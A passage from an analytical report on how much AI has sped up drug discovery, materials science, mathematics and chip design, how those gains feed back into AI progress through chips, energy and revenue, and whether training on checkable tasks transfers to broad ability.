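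Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that AI usually speeds up the work before human trials, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". According to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, the company needs 320 patients for the trial and expects to finish enrolling them in November 2028. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year. The company hopes for results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030.

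Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole project should take about 129 months. Suppose that the first stage would have taken four years without AI instead of 18 months:

| Time for the first stage | Whole project | Speed-up factor for the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 months (assumed, without AI) | 159 months | 1 |
| 18 months (with AI) | 129 months | 1.23 |
| No time at all | 111 months | 1.43 |

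AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs. A single drug still in trials can't show whether AI improves that rate.

Protein designs can be tested faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can do a job that normally requires specialised AI. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins to attach to five targets. Specialised models then worked out the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion,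 a specialised design system, reported 19%. At those rates, a laboratory has to test about nine of GPT-6.2's designs to find one that works, compared with about five of RFdiffusion's, although the two projects' tests may not have been equally hard.

A second experiment had a much higher success rate because it started from proteins that already worked. The models redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions attached. These designs are on the second rung because the laboratory confirmed OpenAI's claims about them. Turning one into a medicine would take the same kind of trials as rentosertib.

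Anthropic announced a more ambitious discovery in September 2026. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that the company's agents found an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, and Anthropic described what they found as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. Anyone can see the pattern in the databases, but its function is still a first-rung prediction.

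Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

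The dispute affects estimates of how much AI contributed, even if Anthropic is right about how its agents worked. If the Copenhagen team already had the result, AI saved only the time the team would have taken to publish it. An estimate that credits AI with the whole discovery may therefore count years of progress when AI saved only months.

### Predicted materials and faulty checks

In materials science, the best-known AI claims ran into trouble between the first rung and the second. In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called GNoME in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Its neural network estimated which of many invented crystals would be stable, meaning that they would not tend to break down into other compounds. Slower physics calculations checked the best candidates, and the results were used to train the network further. The search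 produced 2.2 million structures, of which 381,000 were still stable when compared with all the others.

These numbers count structures predicted by calculation, 736 of which other laboratories had independently made. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that would make them impractical.

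The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, seemed to close the gap between predicting new materials and making them. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and AI interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, also from 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

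Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each product in 2024 and concluded that none was new. The automated analysis of the X-ray measurements was unreliable. The predictions also gave each element fixed places in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share places at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. A laboratory that automates its checks as well as its experiments can therefore report a large speed-up in discovery without having found anything new.

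In a much-discussed 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that scientists at a large company's laboratory discovered 44% more materials when they used an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper is therefore not evidence about AI, and any estimate based on its figures is unreliable.

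### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI's contributions have been much better established in mathematics, where people or programs can check a proof step by step. Four results from 2026 show how the work was divided.

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model found a proof that the conjecture is false, and The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Shortly before, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the conjecture among the ten most important Erdős problems.

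The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial functions that send one point in space to another. A simple test from calculus, the Jacobian determinant, shows whether such a function can be undone near a given point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the original across the whole space. A reader can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the function sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July that this one was very quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

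OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture implies limits on how well any fast method can approximate the best answers to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted a specialist, Dana Moshkovitz, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction.

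This result reached the third rung almost at once because, in the two decades after Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, researchers had proved many theorems that assumed it. One concerns the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. The theorem says that if the conjecture holds, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems thought to have none. Now that AI has proved the conjecture, all these theorems hold without assuming it.

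In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of links, and it makes no random choices, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. The result is confirmed and of great theoretical interest, but users of such algorithms will gain little speed, because a method that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 was already slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist.

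Companies often stress how little guidance their models needed. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR quotes Anthropic's account of Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model. METR points out that even when prompts are generic, human expertise can still go into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

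### Why these fields moved first

An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a mathematical problem without a laboratory, patients or permits, and only one approach has to work. METR's June 2026 progress report found that agents do best where progress is easy to verify, such as finding flaws in software or making programs faster. In these areas, they complete projects that would take experts days or weeks.

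Protein structure had different advantages. Scientists had set a precise goal, predicting shape from sequence, and had run a regular contest since 1994 to score the predictions. They also had experimental structures from which AlphaFold could learn. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures cost about $13 billion to determine. Few other fields have so much consistent data on the exact question they want to answer, so AlphaFold's success does not imply that a similar system could soon identify the causes of dementia, for example.

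Easy checks are not enough on their own for AI to speed up progress. METR's note also covers Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteer developers can test any change by running thousands of games. It has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. The developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

METR suggests several reasons why fields differ. People may have spent far more on AI searches in some fields than in others. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing software flaws. Some problems may be harder for AI than others, some discoveries may be secret, and some fields have poor records. A field that people have already searched thoroughly probably also has fewer easy discoveries left.

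### What counts of papers and discoveries show

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the broadest study so far, covering 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers ran a language model on the titles and abstracts and identified about 311,000 papers that used AI. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations.

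AI may not have caused all of this threefold difference in productivity, because more productive scientists, or those in better-funded laboratories, may take up AI sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. In a study that took account of earlier records, AlphaFold's users published only 2.5% more papers. Most of the AI in the *Nature* data predates today's language models and agents.

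Hao and colleagues also measured the range of subjects the research covers. They represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew equal-sized batches of papers that did and did not use AI, and measured how far each batch spread from its centre. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that build on the same AI study also cite one another 22% less often than papers that build on the same non-AI study, which suggests that many researchers are working separately on the same popular problems.

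This is probably because AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so researchers who use them gather there. AlphaFold had the opposite effect, because it supplied new information about proteins that nobody had studied closely. A narrow AI tool can thus broaden a field by providing missing data, but a tool that depends on existing data can narrow the field. Such a tool adds more to the number of papers than to progress, since several teams may be finding the same thing.

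METR's note counts discoveries instead of papers and looks for a change of pace in 2026. The increase is clearest in cybersecurity. The table gives the number of flaws disclosed in four widely used sets of software, with the 2026 figures converted to a yearly rate:

| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws with an AI credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
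| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Flaws credited to AI account for little of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Either people used AI without saying so, or fear of AI-assisted attacks made them search harder by other means. Many of the new flaws are also minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 new flaws were of low severity. But serious flaws have increased too. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

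The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much less than the number disclosed. The security company VulnCheck found 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45%. The gap may close, because attacks often come months or years after disclosure. But AI may also be finding many flaws that no attacker would have tried to use, in which case the discovery rate overstates the benefit.

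For mathematics, METR looked at lists of open problems that experts had drawn up in advance, which prevents anyone from counting easy problems as breakthroughs. Of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list, 13 were solved from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In the seven and a half months after Green's last revision, mathematicians and AI solved three more, if half of a two-part problem counts as one. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about 11%, so the list is only weak evidence of acceleration. METR made this count in August, before the proofs of October and November.

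The note's third category, better algorithms, shows no clear acceleration. One example is the theoretical limit on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. People made every improvement to that limit, and the six since 2010 have been tiny. AlphaEvolve's improved methods apply only to matrices of particular sizes.

### What still takes time

People now have far more results to deal with than before. The number of combinatorics papers posted to the research-paper website arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Suppose a field's reviewers can handle 400 papers a month and 743 arrive. After a year they would have a backlog of about 4,100 papers, which would take them ten months to clear even if no more came in.

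Reviewers do not have to search a proof for errors if Lean has checked it, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the paper says it means, and decide whether the result is worth other people's attention. The neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth sees a similar problem across science. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, he borrows the comparison of adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

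People may take longer to understand AI-produced results than to review them. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of 2026 nearly all of today's open questions in mathematics would have answers, few of which people would understand. The forecast is extreme, but the spanning tree paper shows the kind of work that would be left for people. Its three authors spent their effort checking and simplifying ideas that a model had produced.

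How much this slows a field depends on how the result will be used. Theorems that assumed the Unique Games Conjecture became unconditional whether or not anyone had understood its proof, and an engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. But a mathematician who wants to apply the new construction to a different problem must first understand it or rely on an AI system that does. In medicine, understanding a drug better does little to shorten the wait, because a trial may still have to follow patients for 52 weeks.

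## How progress in chips, energy and other sciences returns to AI

Most of what AI has contributed to other sciences, such as a drug for scarred lungs, has little to do with AI research. The gains that do return to AI mostly give companies more computing power, through better chip designs, better factories, more electricity or more money to spend. Mathematics can also supply better algorithms. Some of these gains take years to arrive, and computing capacity grows so fast that they may add little by then.

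### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI can speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, including the mining and transport that supply them. Their estimates, which they call very rough, assume that AI does all the work in a loop and that regulation and conflict don't interfere:

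| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room to increase effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make enough new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

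Software has the most room to improve, but its progress is also the most likely to slow down. Research on chips has had much higher returns than research on software, and chip production may have almost no diminishing returns, since twice as many robots can build twice as many factories as long as raw materials last. These two hardware loops could therefore keep accelerating progress after the software loop has weakened.

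The hardware loops will probably also start later. Davidson and colleagues point out that chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training AI, and that hardware experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots. An AI that could do all the intellectual work of the chip industry would already be close to AGI, so the complete hardware loops matter mainly for what happens after AGI. Only partial versions, in which AI helps human engineers, can bring AGI sooner.

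### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known partial example of AI improving the chips that AI runs on. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It does floorplanning, which means deciding where the large components of a chip, such as blocks of memory, should go. Poor placement makes the wires between components longer, so signals take more time and energy to travel.

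AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning:

1. A neural network reads a list of the components and the connections between them.
2. It places the large components on a grid, one at a time.
3. A conventional program fills in the small logic cells, of which there may be millions.
4. The system estimates the length of the wires and how crowded the layout is, and turns these into a score.
5. The network adjusts its choices to get a better score, and starts again.

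The network first trains on other chip designs, so it needs fewer attempts on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who needed months.

Other researchers doubted that reinforcement learning was better than older automated methods. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested a version of Google's method after reconstructing the parts that Google had not released. A commercial tool generally did better than this version, and simulated annealing did better in most tests. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, added a warning that the paper's performance claims were in question.

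Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had skipped the practice on other designs, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature* removed its warning in 2024 after a review. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPU chips, and says that on 25 blocks of one generation the wires were on average 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Production use is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show whether another automated tool would have done as well. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Google's designs are secret.

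The dispute matters less for the date of AGI than it may seem, because wires that are 6% shorter do not make a chip 6% faster, and saving months on floorplanning gets the chip finished sooner only if nothing else delays it.

### What language models have done for chip design

Engineers now use language models at an earlier stage of the design, to rewrite the code that describes a chip's circuits. OpenAI's engineers began using GPT-4o in early 2025 on Jalapeño, the company's first chip for inference (running trained models), according to 凤凰网. The models suggested simpler circuits for adding and multiplying. OpenAI estimates that these changes reduced the area of the chip's vector units by about 13% and its matrix units by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

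The saving for the whole chip is smaller. If matrix units fill 30% of the chip and vector units 10%, the changes free about 4% of its area.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time at about 16 months, measured from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024. AI's share of the time saved is unknown, since OpenAI also credits its partner Broadcom's expertise and the joint development of hardware and software.

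OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Most of that advantage probably comes from building the chip specifically for language models, because savings of 10% to 13% in some circuits are too small to explain it. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others. Inference chips can still help research by running agents and freeing other chips for training.

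In November, OpenAI described similar work for the chip company AMD. OpenAI's models improved parts of AMD's flagship graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies this number to the whole design, but 凤凰网 cautions that it covers particular blocks and that the full chip may not gain as much. AMD has put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions.

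OpenAI says the AMD work achieved about a year's normal design progress in under five months, making that task at least 2.4 times as fast. Suppose a new chip takes 36 months from first design to large-scale production, and this task used to take 12 of those months. Cutting the task to five months shortens the whole project to 29 months, making it 1.24 times as fast. AI does not yet shorten manufacturing and testing in the same way.

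Newer models are better at designing processors. In a test on two small open-source processors, GPT-6.2 Astra got the best average scores for improving existing designs, and on one processor it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written specification, though that task let them leave out features that a real product might need.

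### What a 10% better chip is worth

Any gain in chip design should be judged against the growth already under way. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, which found no statistically significant slowdown since. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock of chips grew faster, at 3.3-fold a year, partly because the measurement starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

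Now suppose that AI finds a design that gets 10% more computing out of every chip for the same money, and that all new chips use it from two years later. By then, total capacity is already 6.25 times what it was when AI found the design. The gain also starts small, because the chips sold earlier stay in use:

| Years after the finding | Capacity without the new design (today = 1) | Share of capacity in newer chips | Extra capacity | Time gained |
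| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0% | 0% | 0 days |
| 3 | 15.6 | 60% | 6.0% | 23 days |
| 4 | 39 | 84% | 8.4% | 32 days |
| 5 | 98 | 94% | 9.4% | 36 days |

The last column shows how much sooner the world reaches the same capacity, which is at most ln(1.1)/ln(2.5) years, or 38 days. The effect on AGI is smaller because algorithms improve too. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and 10% more of it saves only 17 days.

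A single improvement of this size therefore makes little difference, but a steady supply could. If AI finds another 10% improvement every year, new chips five years from now will include three of them. Together they would add at most 33% to capacity, a gain of just under four months.

A chip design can also help more than its raw computing power suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips made each unit of raw computing about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Forecasts that count only raw computing capacity would miss this gain, which matters because agents do a growing share of research.

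### Factories and power stations

Improvements to manufacturing take much longer, unless they fit into existing factories. If 80% of a factory's chips work and better process control raises that to 88%, the factory produces 10% more working chips without a new building. AI could plausibly deliver gains like this within months.

New kinds of transistor take years to reach mass production. IBM and its partners showed a chip built with stacked "nanosheet" transistors in 2017. Samsung began making chips of this general type in 2022, and TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, followed in late 2025. Building more factories also takes years, even when the technology exists. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A discovery made today that needs both a new manufacturing process and a new factory is unlikely to add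 much computing power before the early 2030s.

Companies can sometimes raise output quickly if they have already reserved factory capacity. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Chip supply therefore doesn't always grow smoothly, though one quarter is too little data to establish a trend.

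Chips also need electricity. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Suppose it draws 30 gigawatts, computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt each year. Power demand would then grow 1.67-fold a year and reach nearly 390 gigawatts after five years, about four fifths of the average electricity use of the United States today. More power would therefore mostly sustain the present trend rather than speed it up.

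Power companies can't expand supply quickly by ordinary means. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Data centres can avoid some of this wait by generating their own power. xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, partly by using mobile gas turbines. However, turbines are also in short supply.

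Discoveries in energy science take longer to affect AI. Researchers first made solar cells from perovskites, a family of cheap light-absorbing crystals, in 2009, and the company Oxford PV shipped its first commercial perovskite panels in 2024. AI might have shortened the search for a stable material, but people still have to test panels outdoors and build factories. For the next few years, AI can most easily relieve a power shortage by making chips and software that do more work per watt. In data centres that use it, a chip that does 50% more work per watt has the same effect as a 50% larger power supply.

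### Mathematics that makes training cheaper

A better algorithm can be put to use without building a factory. Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting large grids of numbers. In late 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, a method that balances each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon uses a technique from numerical mathematics that is older than electronic computers. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as the standard method. By July 2025 Moonshot had released a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of it.

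If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, halving the compute needed for training equals more than seven months of ordinary progress. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that, with the standard optimizer tuned equally well, the speedup from alternatives like Muon shrank from 1.4 times for small models to 1.1 times for larger ones, or about one month of progress at that rate.

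People found the Muon optimizer, but AI that is good at mathematics could plausibly find similar methods. The famous results of 2026 are poor evidence that it will do so often. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture mostly shows what fast algorithms cannot do, and a faster way to find spanning trees does not make training cheaper. Any useful method that AI finds will show up in measurements of algorithmic efficiency, so a forecast that also adds it as a benefit from mathematics would count it twice.

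### Revenue that buys more chips

Better models attract more customers, and the revenue buys chips to train and run still better ones. AI doesn't have to be general for this to work. Revenue from a model that is good mainly at coding can fund the training of a more general one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model because extra investment in computing and data could relieve bottlenecks in research.

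Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Customers paid for only part of this spending, since investors also supply money in the hope of later revenue.

More spending does not buy proportionally more computing when chips are scarce. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In a shortage, a company with more revenue can outbid its rivals for chips, which speeds up its own research but does not increase the world's supply. It also has to use many of its chips to serve its paying customers.

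Money may run short as well. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow, but not without limit. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from its current rate of nearly $40 billion a year, in five years it would reach about $40 trillion a year, more than the annual output of the United States economy.

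The revenue loop could still have a larger effect than better chip designs. If extra revenue raised the growth of world capacity from 2.5-fold to threefold a year for two years, capacity would end up 44% higher, equal to almost five months of growth at the old rate. However, only growth above the old trend counts as a gain.

### Which routes can matter within five years

| Route | Time from gain to widespread use | Likely effect on AI progress within five years |
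| --- | --- | --- |
| Better training algorithms from mathematics | Under a year | Days to months for each method, but hard to predict |
| Revenue spent on chips | Months if factories have spare capacity, years if not | Up to several months, until supply or money runs short |
| AI-assisted chip design | About two years | Weeks for one gain of 10%, months for a steady supply |
| Better operation of existing factories | Months to two years | Small |
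| New factories and grid power | Three to five years or more | Mostly keeps the present trend going |
| New manufacturing processes and energy sources | Five to fifteen years | Almost none |

The times are rough judgments based on the cases above. If AGI is only two years away on present trends, nearly all the chips used to train it will have designs that are already finished, and AI can bring it sooner mainly by improving software and bringing in money to buy more of those chips. If AGI is fifteen years away, there is time for new factories and processes to matter, and for several generations of better chips, each helping to design the next.

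## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to general ability

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before covers only well-specified tasks. AGI would also need to choose which of several projects to spend the next six months on, keep a long job going when the first plan fails, and deal with colleagues and clients who want different things. Some definitions also require it to do physical work. Faster research brings AGI closer if practice on checkable tasks improves these abilities too. Otherwise, models could become superb at mathematics and programming while AGI stays almost as far away as before.

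### Algorithms can speed up without broad ability

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capability feeds back into the search for better algorithms, so that search can keep getting faster even if broad capability improves little.

The link between algorithms and broad capability is the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. In an invented example, algorithmic efficiency doubles four times, faster each time. Every doubling adds four points to a test of narrow capability, but the pass-through to broad capability shrinks:

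| Doubling | Months it takes | Narrow points gained | Narrow points per year | Broad points gained | Broad points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5.3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6.9 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9.6 | 1 | 2.4 |

By the fourth doubling, narrow capability is improving 2.4 times as fast as at the start, and broad capability only 0.6 times as fast.

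In the model, broad capability accelerates on its own only if

E + P > 1

*E* is the percentage by which monthly algorithmic improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and *P* is the percentage change in the pass-through over the same step. Algorithmic progress speeds up if *E* is above 1, but growth in broad capability speeds up only if *E* + *P* is above 1. If *E* is 1.2 and *P* is −0.3, the sum is 0.9, so algorithmic progress speeds up while growth in broad capability slows down.

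The pass-through could shrink if broad abilities need data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Their best guess for capability in general, though, is that the pass-through stays roughly constant, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily with each doubling of training compute. But most of the index's benchmarks have answers that are easy to score, so its steady rise is better evidence about narrow capability than about broad capability.

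Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Such a model could learn an unfamiliar job much as a new employee does.

### What training on checkable tasks has done elsewhere

Researchers can measure transfer on a small scale by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

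Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. One was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other was trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. On a coding test, the reinforcement learning version's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitation version's fell to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, the reinforcement learning version stayed about level, at 70.0%, while the imitation version fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. More than 20 published models showed a similar pattern. Whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks therefore depends heavily on the training method, and training by imitation can make a model less general.

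Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the tasks from the effect of the reward. They trained copies of a model with four billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised competition mathematics and others open-ended chat. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a second AI model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. The table shows the main results from both studies, all for reinforcement learning:

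| Study | Practice and reward | Test | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics, answer check | Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics, answer check | Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics, answer check | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, answer check | Coding | 58.5 | 82.9 |
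| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, answer check | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, answer check | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Chat, reward model | Mathematics | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Chat, reward model | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 79.4 |
| Yin and colleagues | Chat, reward model | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 61.2 |

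On one conversation test, training a model on 5,000 mathematics problems produced 71% of the gain that training on chat did. On the other test, it produced 45%. More checkable data didn't close the gap. A model from another project, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, did about as well at conversation as the mathematics-trained model.

Transfer worked better from chat to mathematics than the reverse. The model trained on chat scored 79.2% in mathematics, almost the same as the 79.8% of the model trained on mathematics. A company that wants general ability may therefore do better to reward a wider range of tasks than to add more problems with a single right answer.

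AI judges scored the conversation tests, and a different judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. More importantly, Yin and colleagues did not test long tasks, and a long project requires far more than a good reply to one message.

Transfer also depends on which subject a model is trained on and which it is tested on. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved coding, and vice versa. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with coding. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra, although they remained poor at the games.

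A model's mathematics seems to improve with training in almost any subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four subjects raised a model's mathematics score by about 20 percentage points, but that skill at logic and puzzles came mainly from practising them. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the same base model gained only about eight points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers train and test the model.

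A likely explanation is that these models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and practice at careful reasoning helped them use it. This fits another result from Yin and colleagues, in which 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics and all of it in coding. If transfer mostly brings out what a model has already learned from text, it should be weaker for abilities that text seldom records. People publish finished proofs and programs far more often than accounts of how they managed a two-year project, including the dead ends.

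The models in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards, so the percentages probably don't apply to frontier models. But the experiments do rule out the extreme views that practice on checkable tasks improves no other abilities or that it improves all abilities equally.

### Building general ability out of services

The collection of specialised services that Drexler envisages can be general if some of the services can build new ones for unfamiliar tasks. How general the collection is then depends on how quickly it can build them and how few resources that takes.

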